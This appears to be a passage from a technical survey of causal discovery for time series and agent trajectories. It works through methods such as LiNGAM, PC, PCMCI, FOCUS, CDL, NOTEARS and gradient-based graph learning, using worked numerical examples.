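A learner that allows only arrows from one step to the next will estimate a direct effect of the steering on the dashboard, with a coefficient of 0.25. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) warns that ignoring same-step influences can greatly change the estimated effects of past values.

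Once the same-step arrow is allowed, time order no longer determines its direction, but earlier variables sometimes do. The old reading w(t) affects w(t+1) but not x(t+1). If the same-step arrow runs from distance to dashboard, w(t) and x(t+1) are therefore both causes of w(t+1) and form a v-structure, which can be detected in the data. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) proved a general result in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*. If every variable has a self-link, the distribution is faithful and the summary graph has no cycles, the data identify all arrows, including those within a step. This holds even with linear equations and Gaussian noise, where data without a time order would leave directions undetermined.

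The method found the correct graph in 83% of 100 simulated datasets of that type, each 2,000 steps long. A standard Granger test found it in 13%. The Granger test does badly here because when two variables have a same-step link, each helps to predict the other, so the test tends to report arrows both ways.

The condition on cycles is a problem for agent data, because steering and distance affect each other over time. A driver looks before steering, so the order within a time step is known. The order may not be known for two people carrying a table, because each adjusts to the other within a fraction of a second. If each person's past also influences both present positions, no v-structure reveals the direction of influence between those positions.

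The shape of the noise can then help identify the causal direction. In the simplest case, Y = φX + N, where φ is not zero and N is independent of X. We can also write X as a multiple of Y plus noise independent of Y only if X and N are both Gaussian. For example, let X and N each be a coin toss worth +1 or −1, and let Y = X + N. In the true direction, the error Y − X is N, which is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of X is Y/2, and the error is (X − N)/2. This error is zero when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. It depends on Y, so the reverse model fails. If X and N were Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not use it to identify the causal direction.

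Shimizu and colleagues extended this to any number of variables in 2006 with the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM). The time-series version first predicts each variable from the past, then applies the same idea to the prediction errors. According to *Composable Causality* (2026), this version requires linear equations that stay the same over time, no hidden common causes, no cycles within a time step, and independent noise terms of which at most one is Gaussian. In the 2012 simulations, where all the noise was Gaussian, the method found the correct graph only 19% of the time.

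Additive noise models do not require linearity. Each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, X_j = f_j(causes) + N_j. For two variables, the direction is identifiable except in five special families of functions and distributions, of which the linear Gaussian case is the best known. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, the direction is identifiable whenever f is nonlinear. Linear Gaussian equations are also identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance, but this assumption depends on the units. Converting one variable from metres to centimetres changes its noise variance and breaks the assumption.

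Researchers sometimes invoke these results where they are not needed. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cao, Feng and colleagues apply a version of LiNGAM to trajectories to find which state variables and actions affect the reward. The direction of these causal arrows is already known, because the reward is a response to the state and action. Peters and colleagues (2012) also caution against applying methods for independent samples directly to time series, because a common history alone can make variables dependent.

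*CausalPlan* (2025) claims that data from one fixed policy identify both the graph and the functions that determine an agent's next action, assuming additive noise, faithfulness and no hidden causes. Time order already determines the direction of these arrows. The noise assumption also fits badly because the actions are binary variables. If a function of the causes plus independent noise always equals 0 or 1, then either the causes make no difference or the noise is constant. The assumption therefore excludes any agent whose choices depend on its situation but are partly random.

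### The right graph with the wrong equations

Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what would happen if someone intervened) and imagining (what would have happened had things gone differently on a particular occasion). In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that for almost all structural causal models, matching the data at one level does not determine the answers at the next. This holds for neural networks flexible enough to represent any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values. The graph and the assumptions above allow a learner to answer questions about doing from observational data, but not questions about imagining.

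Suppose action 0 succeeds with probability 0.25 and action 1 with probability 0.75. The learner has learned these probabilities correctly, along with the correct graph, in which only the action affects the outcome. On one occasion the agent took action 0 and succeeded. Would action 1 have succeeded too?

Three sets of structural equations agree with everything the learner knows:

- *Shared threshold.* Nature draws one number U between 0 and 1. Action 0 succeeds if U is at most 0.25, and action 1 if U is at most 0.75.
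- *Separate draws.* Nature draws an independent number for each action and compares it with that action's threshold.
- *Opposite ends.* Nature draws one number U. Action 0 succeeds if U is at most 0.25, and action 1 if U is above 0.25.

| On a given occasion | Shared threshold | Separate draws | Opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions would succeed | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Only action 0 would succeed | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
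| Only action 1 would succeed | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Neither would succeed | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| **Chance that action 1 would have succeeded, given that action 0 did** | **1** | **0.75** | **0** |

In every column the top two rows add up to 0.25, and the first and third add up to 0.75. An experimenter can try only one action on a given occasion, so they would learn only those two totals even from unlimited randomised trials. Given only those totals, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

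Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, discuss monotonicity, the assumption that leads to the shared threshold. Under this assumption, an action that raises the chance of success never turns a success into a failure. They describe it as plausible but untestable. With more than two outcomes, even a single shared draw does not determine what another action would have led to. In their example, an action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent took the first action and reached state 2. If the states are laid along the line from 0 to 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative would have led to state 3. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4, and no data can show which order is right.

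Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an outcome changes only to one that has become relatively more likely. This rules out the move to state 3, because the probability of state 3 fell while that of state 2 stayed the same. In the two-action example, the condition also implies that action 1 is certain to succeed.

Others calculate the range of possible counterfactual probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive exact formulas for the highest and lowest values, which avoids a search over every possible pattern of responses. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 10⁴⁰ such patterns. In one of their small examples, a transition with an ordinary probability of 0.4 has a counterfactual probability anywhere from 0 to 1 without further assumptions. Oberst and Sontag's model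 gives 0.35. The range narrows to exactly 0.4 after adding stability and a second condition, that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case and failing to see a possible outcome cannot make it more likely.

Estimating probabilities from data adds a second source of uncertainty. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, describe a sepsis patient who would apparently have avoided a bad outcome with a different dose, but under other probabilities that fit the same records, changing the dose would not have been enough. More records would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the structural equations.

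This matters to someone who wants to know whether a different decision would have saved a particular patient, or who edits recorded trajectories to create extra training data. It doesn't affect an agent planning ahead, because the agent needs only the probability of each outcome under each action.

Trajectories cannot confirm the assumption of additive noise, which makes it possible to calculate the noise and so answer counterfactual questions. If the car was 1 unit from the centre, the driver steered by −1 and the next distance was 0.6, then u must have been 0.2, and without steering the next distance would have been 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. But if u is distributed symmetrically around zero, a second model in which its sign flips whenever the driver does not steer left gives every trajectory the same probability under any policy, while the next distance without steering becomes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.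 Peters, Mooij and colleagues construct a similar pair of models and use additive noise only to find the graph, without claiming that it can answer counterfactual questions.

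## Finding edges by testing conditional independence

Wang and colleagues proved that whether there is an arrow between two variables depends only on whether they are still dependent when all other variables at the present time step are held fixed. Their theorem assumes this is known, but a learner has to estimate it from a limited number of transitions. Methods differ mainly in which variables they hold fixed and how strong a dependence they require before drawing an arrow.

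### A test by hand

Give each of the three noise terms in the lane example (u, e and v) a variance of 1, and suppose a learner wants to know which variables at step t directly cause the next distance x(t+1). With unlimited data it would find these values:

| Variable at step t | Arrow to x(t+1)? | Correlation with x(t+1) | Partial correlation, other two fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance x(t) | yes | 0.40 | 0.57 |
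| Steering a(t) | yes | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Dashboard w(t) | no | 0.08 | 0 |

Ordinary correlations don't reliably show which variables affect the next distance. Steering moves the car, but it is more weakly correlated with the next distance than the dashboard reading is, even though the reading has no effect. The driver steers left when the car is on the right, and one step later the car is usually still a little to the right. This contributes about −0.6 to the covariance between steering and the next distance, while the driver's random wavering contributes +0.5, so the two almost cancel and the correlation is weak.

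Partial correlation removes the first contribution. It holds the present distance fixed by subtracting from each variable the part that the distance predicts. This leaves e(t) from the steering, −x(t) + e(t), and 0.5e(t) + u(t) from the next distance. These remainders have a covariance of 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.25, so their correlation is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45. Fixing the dashboard reading as well does not change this result. The dashboard's 0.08 disappears because it arose only from earlier distances that influenced both the reading and the car's later position.

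With finite data, no estimate is exactly zero, so a test computes a p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero. A few dozen transitions are enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.45.

### Granger causality

The simplest Granger test, which uses two series, checks whether adding the past of X improves a prediction of Y from its own past by more than chance would allow. A third series that drives both can easily make X appear to cause Y when it does not. The usual remedy is to include the past of every recorded variable in the prediction. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) calls this full conditional independence testing.

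For the next distance in the lane example, full conditioning gives the right answer. For the steering it does not, because the driver reacts to the distance within the same step and the test looks only at earlier ones. Substituting the equation for x(t) gives

a(t) = −0.9x(t−1) − 0.5a(t−1) − u(t−1) + e(t)

so the test reports that the driver's previous steering affects the present steering directly. The driver, however, looks only at the road.

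Full conditioning also makes real links harder to detect. Runge and colleagues show this with a well-understood climate link, the effect of surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific (the El Niño index) on air temperatures over British Columbia. In 468 months of data, the two series had a correlation of about 0.3 at a lag of two months, but they were also correlated in the impossible direction, from Canada to the Pacific. Conditioning on six months of both series removed the impossible link and reduced the real correlation to 0.1, which was still significant.

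The researchers then added an artificial variable Z, which responds to El Niño but has no effect on Canada. The test found the real link in only 53% of simulated versions of Z. The figure was 85% when they made Z independent of El Niño, so most of the loss came from the correlation between the two. Holding Z fixed removed some of the variation in El Niño that the test needed to detect the link. Adding six more irrelevant variables reduced detection to 40%. Including more variables can prevent false links, but it also risks missing true ones.

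### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tries to hold as few variables fixed as possible:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two that are independent.
3. Test each remaining link with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on, removing the link as soon as some test finds independence.
4. Give the surviving links directions, starting with the v-structures.

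In a trajectory, time order settles most of step 4. Step 2 is the weak point for agent data. Suppose a learner has 1,000 transitions of the car, each from a separate run, and tests at the 5% level. The link between steering and the next distance, with a correlation of −0.05, survives the first round only about 35% of the time, while the useless dashboard's link survives about 76% of the time. A later round removes the dashboard's link, but PC never restores a deleted link. An agent that corrects disturbances tends to produce this sort of near-cancellation, so starting with small conditioning sets is riskier here than with, say, survey data.

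Successive steps of a trajectory resemble each other, which causes another problem. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that this autocorrelation reduces the number of effectively independent observations, so tests report dependence where none exists. If two unrelated series each keep 90% of their previous value and add fresh noise at every step, 1,000 steps are equivalent to only about 105 independent observations for estimating their correlation. A test that assumes 1,000 independent observations will report a link just over half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

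### PCMCI

Runge and colleagues designed PCMCI to deal with both irrelevant conditions and autocorrelation. It has two stages.

The first stage makes a short list of likely causes for each variable. It starts with the past values of every series, up to a maximum lag, and drops those uncorrelated with the target. It then drops those that become independent of the target after conditioning on the strongest remaining candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on. The significance level is deliberately lenient, so the list usually contains the true causes along with a few false ones.

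The second stage, the momentary conditional independence test, tests every possible link. To test whether X at an earlier time causes Y now, it holds fixed the listed causes of both X and Y. Fixing the causes of Y removes indirect paths and common causes. Fixing the causes of X removes what X has carried over from its own past, which keeps the rate of false links near the chosen level. The second stage also tests links that did not make the first list, so it would recover the car's steering, because the 0.45 is easy to detect once the distance is fixed.

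The learner still has to choose the maximum lag. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, ran a later version of the method on a game in which a door opens three steps after an agent toggles it. The method found none of the true links until the maximum lag reached three, when it found about 60% of them.

That later version, PCMCI+, also detects links within a single time step. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* reports that in tests it found many more true links than PC when autocorrelation was high, and about as many when it was low. Like PCMCI, it assumes no hidden confounders (*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data*).

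### FOCUS: which variables to hold fixed

If the state contains everything about the past that matters, there is no need to search over lags or sets of variables to condition on. FOCUS, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2022, adapts PC to this case. To test whether a variable at step t affects one at step t+1, it conditions on all the other variables at step t and on no other variable at step t+1.

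The first rule blocks chains and forks that run through the present, and the second avoids colliders. Suppose the dashboard that responds at once now has the noise v(t) added, so that its new reading w(t+1) is a collider between the old reading and the next distance. Holding w(t+1) fixed, along with the present distance and steering, gives a partial correlation of −0.23 between the old reading and the next distance, because among moments with the same new reading, a higher old reading tends to go with a smaller next distance.

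Zhu and colleagues use a kernel test, which compares pairs of observations with a similarity function and so detects curved relationships without assuming their shape. Each test gives a p-value. They keep the edges with small enough p-values and mask all other inputs to a neural network.

FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible arrows correctly against the true graph, averaged over five runs with a million samples. Accuracy fell to 62% when a linear test replaced the kernel test, and to 65% when the test held fixed all other variables, including those at t+1. An adapted version of Ke and colleagues' gradient method scored 52% with ten times as many samples. Its probabilities for almost every arrow stayed near 50%, which is unsurprising because the original method scores graphs on data with interventions and these recordings had none.

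Zhu and colleagues do not say which recordings these accuracies come from, but the figures almost certainly come from their toy car simulator, which they built partly so that they would know the true graph. The car has six state variables and one action, which makes 42 possible arrows, so at an accuracy of 0.993 FOCUS would make about one mistake in every three or four runs. But they had three sets of car recordings that differed greatly in variety, and the accuracy on one may not hold for the others.

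They also used the learned models to train policies, and here they report each data set separately. The random data came from random policies. The fixed-policy data came from a single, partly trained policy, and the replay data from the whole course of that policy's training. MOPO is a standard algorithm that learns a model from all the inputs and penalises plans where the model is uncertain. FOCUS is MOPO with the causal mask added. The scores are average returns, with the spread across runs:

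| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO, no graph | Adapted gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
| Car, fixed policy | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
| Car, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, fixed policy | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

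FOCUS had the highest average on five of the six data sets, although the spreads are wide and its lead over MOPO on the pendulum's replay data is well within them. All three methods failed on the car's fixed-policy data, and Zhu and colleagues do not count the gradient method's −5.4 as a success. Those recordings follow a single path from start to destination. If the car also keeps a constant speed, its velocity in one direction nearly determines its velocity in the other, so a learner can attribute the car's movement to the wrong one. When the researchers mixed the more varied replay data into the fixed-policy data, FOCUS did well with only a small share of it, while MOPO needed a large share.

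### CDL: one masked network per variable

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which Wang and colleagues also published in 2022, replaces the p-value with conditional mutual information (CMI). CMI measures how much worse predictions get without a variable. In the lane example, when predicting the next distance, the CMI is 0.19 for the current distance, 0.11 for the steering and zero for the dashboard reading. CDL draws an arrow wherever the CMI reaches a threshold.

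Testing every possible edge directly would need a separate model for each pair of variables, or 529 models for the 23 state variables in the robot task described below. CDL trains only 23 networks, one for each variable it predicts. Each network turns every input into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest number at each position across the lists. To leave out an input, the program sets every number in its list to minus infinity, so none of them is ever the largest. At each training step, the network learns to predict from all inputs, from all but one chosen at random, and (less often) from only the causes found so far. The program then uses data kept out of training to measure how much leaving out each input worsens the predictions.

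Wang and colleagues compared CDL with a method that learns the mask directly and penalises the number of inputs. In a simulated chemistry task in which objects change one another's colours, CDL got 99.1% to 100% of arrows right and the other method got 97.7% to 99.7%. In the robot task, where an arm moves a block among fixed and randomly moving objects, CDL got 90.2% right and the other method got 84.4%.

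With 23 state variables and one action as possible causes, and 23 possible effects, the robot task has 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows. CDL classified 90.2% of them correctly and got about 54 wrong. Nearly all the errors were missed arrows, since 98% of the arrows it drew were real but it found only 61% of the real ones. This implies that about 135 of the 552 possible arrows exist, so a learner that drew none would score about 76%, which makes 90.2% much less impressive than it sounds. Most of the missed arrows ran from objects that can block the arm, because the arm seldom touched them.

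The threshold also makes the result look better than it would in practice, where the true graph is unknown. Wang and colleagues chose it after training, as the value that best balanced false and missing arrows when compared with the true graph, and they did the same for the competing method. The competing method did better on the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all thresholds, scoring 0.893 against 0.805.

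A causal graph should keep a model's predictions accurate when irrelevant variables change. When irrelevant variables took values that had never occurred in training, CDL predicted about as well as before, while the accuracy of models that used every input fell by 60 to 90% in some of the complex settings.

None of these results came from passively recorded behaviour. For the robot task, CDL trains a policy to collect its own data and rewards it for reaching transitions that a model with all the inputs predicts better than the current causal model does, because the graph is probably missing an arrow there. With 1.8 million transitions from each policy, the graph was 90.2% right with this policy, 89.1% right with one that chose among skills at random, and 88.9% right with one rewarded for prediction error. The random policy's data led to more false arrows. The policy rewarded for prediction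 error kept moving the block, because a moving block is hard to predict, and so it seldom touched the other objects.

These gaps amount to about six arrows, and all three policies could choose their own actions. An investigator working from recordings of somebody else's robot can't choose the actions, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show how well CDL would do on such recordings.

### CBM: learning to score outcomes

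A robot has no effect on a block until they touch. Networks that directly predict the block's next position tend to smooth over such abrupt changes, which makes their estimates of CMI unreliable. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) introduced a successor to CDL called Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), which instead trains a network to score possible next values. The network learns to score the true next value above randomly drawn alternatives, and it predicts the value with the highest score.

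The existing technique for estimating CMI from such scores overestimated it for two reasons. First, it trained an extra network to capture only what the variable under test adds, but this network also learned to predict the outcome from the other variables. CBM drops the extra network and subtracts the score without the variable from the score with it. Second, when an outcome is almost certain, as when a block is left untouched, the scores have a very sharp peak that random alternatives almost never land near. CBM penalises large and steep scores, which flattens the peak.

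On the same recorded data, the scoring networks got 90.5% of arrows right in a block-moving task, compared with 87.5% for networks that predict directly. In a task with an L-shaped tool, the figures were 85.5% and 82.6%. These differences of about three points amount to 67 pairs of variables in the block task and 48 in the tool task. The tasks differ from CDL's, so the 90.5% is not comparable with the earlier 90.2%.

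A small improvement in the graph greatly improved the choice of variables for a task. CBM uses the graph to select the variables that affect the reward, the variables that affect those, and so on, so one false arrow can bring in a whole chain of irrelevant variables. For picking up a block, the scoring networks classified 95.7% of variables correctly as needed or not, against 53.2% for direct prediction. This comparison used the true reward arrows, so it tests only the graph of the environment. Otherwise, CBM finds the reward arrows itself by checking how much worse it predicts the reward without each variable. This corrects a defect in CDL, which drops any variable that the agent's actions neither affect nor interact with, such as traffic lights for a self-driving car.

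### Where to draw the line

Each of these methods needs a threshold for how much dependence counts as an arrow. A fixed significance level of 5% would be a poor choice for a large graph, because the tests would add about one in twenty of the absent arrows by chance. In CDL's robot task, that would be about 21 false arrows.

FOCUS sorts the p-values, divides each by its rank, and puts the threshold just before the largest jump. Suppose the six tests in the lane give 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 for the four real arrows, and 0.40 and 0.90 for the two absent ones. After dividing by rank, the largest jump is from 0.003 to 0.40, which is the right place. Without the division, the largest gap would be between 0.40 and 0.90, and cutting there would add a false arrow. The rule needs a clear gap, and the p-values of weak causes tend to fall in it. Zhu and colleagues also incorrectly describe the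 p-value as the probability that two variables are independent. With enough data, the p-value goes to zero for any real dependence, however slight, and for a false dependence caused by faulty measurements.

A threshold on CMI has the opposite weakness, because the learner will miss a weak arrow however much data it has. With a threshold of 0.01, one of the values in CDL's experiments, it will never find the car's steering arrow if the driver's unsteadiness is less than about 28% as large as the noise in the car's movement. The arrow is then missing from the graph because the driver drove so steadily.

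Large conditioning sets cause a related problem. Tests that sort the conditioning variables into bins quickly run out of data, because splitting 23 variables into just "high" and "low" gives more than eight million combinations, most of which would be empty. Networks like CDL's can handle many inputs, but not two inputs that are nearly the same. Suppose the car has a second position sensor, accurate to within about 0.1. Once the test conditions on that reading, the true distance adds almost no information, and its CMI falls from 0.19 to 0.004. The sensor's own CMI is zero, since it does not move the car. A learner with a threshold of 0.01 deletes both edges and learns a model in which the car's position has no influence on where it goes next.

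A wrongly deleted arrow can also corrupt the training data. Cao and colleagues estimate each variable's influence on the reward and compare it with a fixed threshold. They then create extra training examples by swapping the values of below-threshold variables between recorded transitions. If one of those variables does affect the reward, the new examples are false.

### Newer work, mostly on several agents

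Newer work mostly uses FOCUS and CDL as starting points and baselines. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CDL's test to whole objects, which takes far fewer comparisons. In CDL's robot task, grouping the 23 state variables into eight objects would reduce the number of possible arrows from 529 to 64. But an arrow between objects doesn't show which of an object's properties matter.

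Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025), in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference*, ran the PC algorithm separately for each of several agents that learn together. They first grouped continuous observations into categories, and they treated each agent's actions as interventions. This is valid because they collected the data with a random policy, but it would not be if the agents had chosen actions based on their observations. They then used the learned model to predict the reward of each possible action and filtered out the least promising ones.

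The filter helped independently learning agents in a navigation task but did not help, or did harm, in two tasks that require more cooperation. It did help in those two tasks when used with two algorithms designed for cooperation. Briglia and colleagues did not check the learned graphs against the true ones and acknowledge that wrong graphs may explain some of the failures. Running PC separately for each agent also leaves the other agents' behaviour out of the model.

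Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 study is larger and tests more directly whether the graph matters. They used PCMCI+ on recordings of agents that open doors in sequence, avoid collisions or give way in a corridor. The agents followed an expert policy but acted at random with some probability. The researchers discarded every link within a single time step, assuming that the agents' shared intentions create only such links. In all the tasks, the graph's error fell steadily as the share of random actions rose.

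In noughts and crosses, they compared PCMCI with plain PC. PCMCI's error fell quickly even with 100 games and 25% random moves. PC failed with 10 games, and still had some error after a million games of entirely random moves. Their measure of error compares the eigenvalues of the learned and true graphs, so it would miss the mistake if the learned graph were correct except that two variables had swapped places. It is therefore reassuring that prediction models given the learned graph did about as well as models given the true one, provided the games included random moves. Models given the same number of arrows in random places did worse every time, by a factor of 10,000 or more with a million games.

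Yet models often predicted well without a correct graph. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs predicted better under unfamiliar policies, but only because more data from random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. Among models trained with the same share of random actions, the association disappeared. When agents could see the whole state, a model with no graph predicted as well as one with the learned graph. The learned graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph led to worse predictions than no graph.

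## Learning the graph and the mechanisms together by gradient descent

A score-based method scores whole graphs, whereas independence tests determine a graph one arrow at a time. The score improves when the equations predict the data better and worsens with each added arrow, and the method looks for the graph with the best score. This search is hard because the number of graphs without cycles grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. In *DAGs with NO TEARS*, Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) put the limit of exact search at a few dozen variables. Their method, NOTEARS, replaces the search over graphs with gradient descent.

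### Ruling out cycles with a smooth penalty

In its basic form NOTEARS assumes linear equations. It stores the weights of d variables in a d × d matrix W, where a zero means no arrow, and minimises half the squared prediction error, added up over the variables, plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The λ term pushes weak weights to zero. If cycles were allowed, the best W would simply predict every variable from all the others, so Zheng and colleagues add the condition

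h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

W∘W is W with every weight squared, so all its entries are non-negative and one cycle cannot cancel another. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal. In the k-th power of W∘W, each diagonal entry adds up the routes of k arrows that lead from a variable back to itself. The exponential is the sum of all these powers, with the k-th divided by k!. Its first term is the identity matrix, whose trace is d, so the formula subtracts d. Therefore h is zero exactly when no route returns to its start.

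For two variables with weight a in one direction and b in the other, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2. If either weight is zero, there is no cycle and h is zero. With both at 0.5 it is 0.06, and with both at 1 it is 1.09. Because h changes smoothly, the program can use its gradient to determine which weights to shrink. It increases the penalty on non-zero h until the cycles have almost vanished, then deletes the small weights that remain. It may stop at a local optimum, although Zheng and colleagues found scores close to the global optimum.

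The graph with the best score may not be the true one. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each has variance 1. The model X → Y has an error of 1 for X and 1 for Y, a total of 2. The model Y → X has an error of 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, a total of 2.5, so the method picks the true direction. If X is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, the true model's total error becomes 10,001 and the false model's becomes 5,002, so the method reverses the arrow.

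### Why time needs no such penalty

Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, extended the method to time series. They model the variables at one step as

x(t) = x(t)W + x(t−1)A + noise

with further lags if necessary. W holds the arrows within a step and A the arrows from the step before. Arrows in A only run forward in time, so they can never close a loop, and only W needs the penalty. For the car in its lane, the only same-step arrow runs from distance to steering. A learner who knows that the driver looks before steering can drop h altogether, and what remains is a separate penalised regression for each variable.

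In simulations with 5 to 100 variables and 500 samples, DYNOTEARS scored close to 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of drawn arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found. It also did best of the four methods tested when there were 100 variables and only 50 samples. A competing method that estimated W and A separately mistook some same-step arrows for lagged ones. The dashboard that responds at once would cause the same error.

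The equations must be linear, and the noise must be either non-Gaussian or Gaussian with the same variance for every variable. In practice the method relies mainly on equal variance, because squared error depends only on variances and covariances, not on the shape of the noise. When Pamfil and colleagues analysed the daily returns of 97 large companies, they rescaled every series to variance 1 so that the penalty would not favour the steadier stocks. Two variables rescaled in this way have the same squared error whichever way the arrow between them points, so only the other stocks or the previous day's returns can favour one direction.

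*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* adds that the graph must be the same in every series. Trajectories from several drivers break this rule if only one driver watches the dashboard.

### Masks with a price on each arrow

If every arrow runs from one step to the next, the learner only has to decide which inputs each variable needs. It can multiply each input to a neural network by a mask, and train the network and the mask together to minimise

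prediction error + λ × (sum of the arrow probabilities σ(γ))

Wang and colleagues tested CDL against a method of this kind. If prediction error is the average negative log-probability of the outcome, adding an arrow lowers the penalised loss when it raises the average log-probability by more than λ. When all the other causes are already in the graph, that gain is the conditional mutual information (CMI), so λ acts as a CMI threshold.

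The gain also depends on which other arrows are present, and for an agent that corrects disturbances the difference can be large. These are the gains for the car's next distance, with every noise term at variance 1:

| Causes included | Gain | Net gain, λ = 0.05 | Net gain, λ = 0.09 | Net gain, λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering only | 0.001 | −0.049 | −0.089 | −0.099 |
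| Distance only | 0.087 | 0.037 | −0.003 | −0.013 |
| Distance and steering | 0.199 | 0.099 | 0.019 | −0.001 |

At λ = 0.05 the true graph scores best by a wide margin. At 0.09 it still scores best, but a learner that started with no arrows and added them one at a time would stop immediately, because neither arrow alone improves the fit enough to offset its penalty. Starting every arrow's probability at 0.5 reduces this risk, since half the graphs that the learner tries for one arrow already contain the other. At 0.10 the empty graph scores best, so the learned model has nothing influencing where the car goes next.

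### The three phases

Ke and colleagues alternate between training γ and θ on data from a system that undergoes repeated outside interventions. They assume that every variable is categorical and observed. Each intervention changes the mechanism of one randomly chosen variable and ends before the next begins. The learner doesn't control which variable is changed or how.

The fitting phase uses data from the undisturbed system. The learner draws a graph from its current probability distribution over graphs, takes a batch of data, and adjusts θ to make the data more probable under that graph. It repeats this about 10,000 times with new graphs, so the networks learn to predict from many different sets of inputs. When the researchers instead gave every network all its inputs throughout this phase, the method could not recover even three-variable chains and forks.

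The scoring phase starts with an intervention. If the target is unknown, the learner takes it to be the variable whose log-likelihood has fallen furthest. It then draws about 25 graphs and, with θ frozen, measures how well each predicts the new data. The score leaves out the target variable, because its old mechanism did not produce its new values.

In the update phase, the learner raises γ for arrows that appear in the graphs that predicted well and lowers it for the others. It also penalises cycles and the number of arrows. The cycle penalty is similar to h but takes less computation, because it acts only on pairs of variables with arrows both ways. Ke and colleagues did not find penalising longer cycles worth the extra computing time.

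### One update, worked through

Bengio and colleagues derived the rule for changing γ. Take a single arrow with probability p = σ(γ). Let L₁ be the likelihood of the effect's new values if the arrow is present, and L₀ their likelihood if it is absent. The learner's overall probability for the data is the average of the two, weighted by its belief, and the loss is

R = −log[pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀]

As γ changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so

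dR/dγ = −p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀) / [pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀] = p − pL₁ / [pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀]

The last fraction is Bayes' rule, and it gives the probability of the arrow after seeing the new data. The gradient is therefore the old belief minus the new one. With many possible arrows the learner cannot sum over every graph, so it draws K of them and estimates

g_ij = Σ_k (σ(γ_ij) − c_ij^(k)) L_i^(k) / Σ_k L_i^(k)

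where c_ij^(k) is 1 if the k-th graph contains the arrow from j to i, and L_i^(k) is the likelihood of variable i under that graph. The estimate has a bias that disappears as K grows.

Suppose p = 0.5, and the learner draws one graph with the arrow, which gives a likelihood of 0.04, and one without it, which gives 0.01. Then

g = [(0.5 − 1) × 0.04 + (0.5 − 0) × 0.01] / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.015 / 0.05 = −0.3

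Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the step size, from γ. With a step size of 1, γ rises from 0 to 0.3, and the probability of the arrow rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

A likelihood is a product over examples, so real updates are often larger than this. If the arrow makes each of 100 examples 5% more probable, the total ratio is about 130 to 1, and the gradient at p = 0.5 is −0.49, close to its limit of −0.5.

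Ke and colleagues give the same formula but describe L as a log-likelihood, which would reverse the update. If adding an arrow raises the likelihood of the data from 0.01 to 0.04, the log-likelihood rises from −4.61 to −3.22. Putting these logarithms into the formula gives a gradient of +0.09, which lowers the arrow's probability even though the arrow made the data four times as likely. The method could hardly have worked that way, so the experiments presumably used likelihoods, as the derivation requires.

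### Results

The results are structural Hamming distances, where 0 means the learned graph matches the true one. Asia is a small textbook network about lung disease, and Sachs is a network of proteins. Ke and colleagues report the worst of five runs for their own method.

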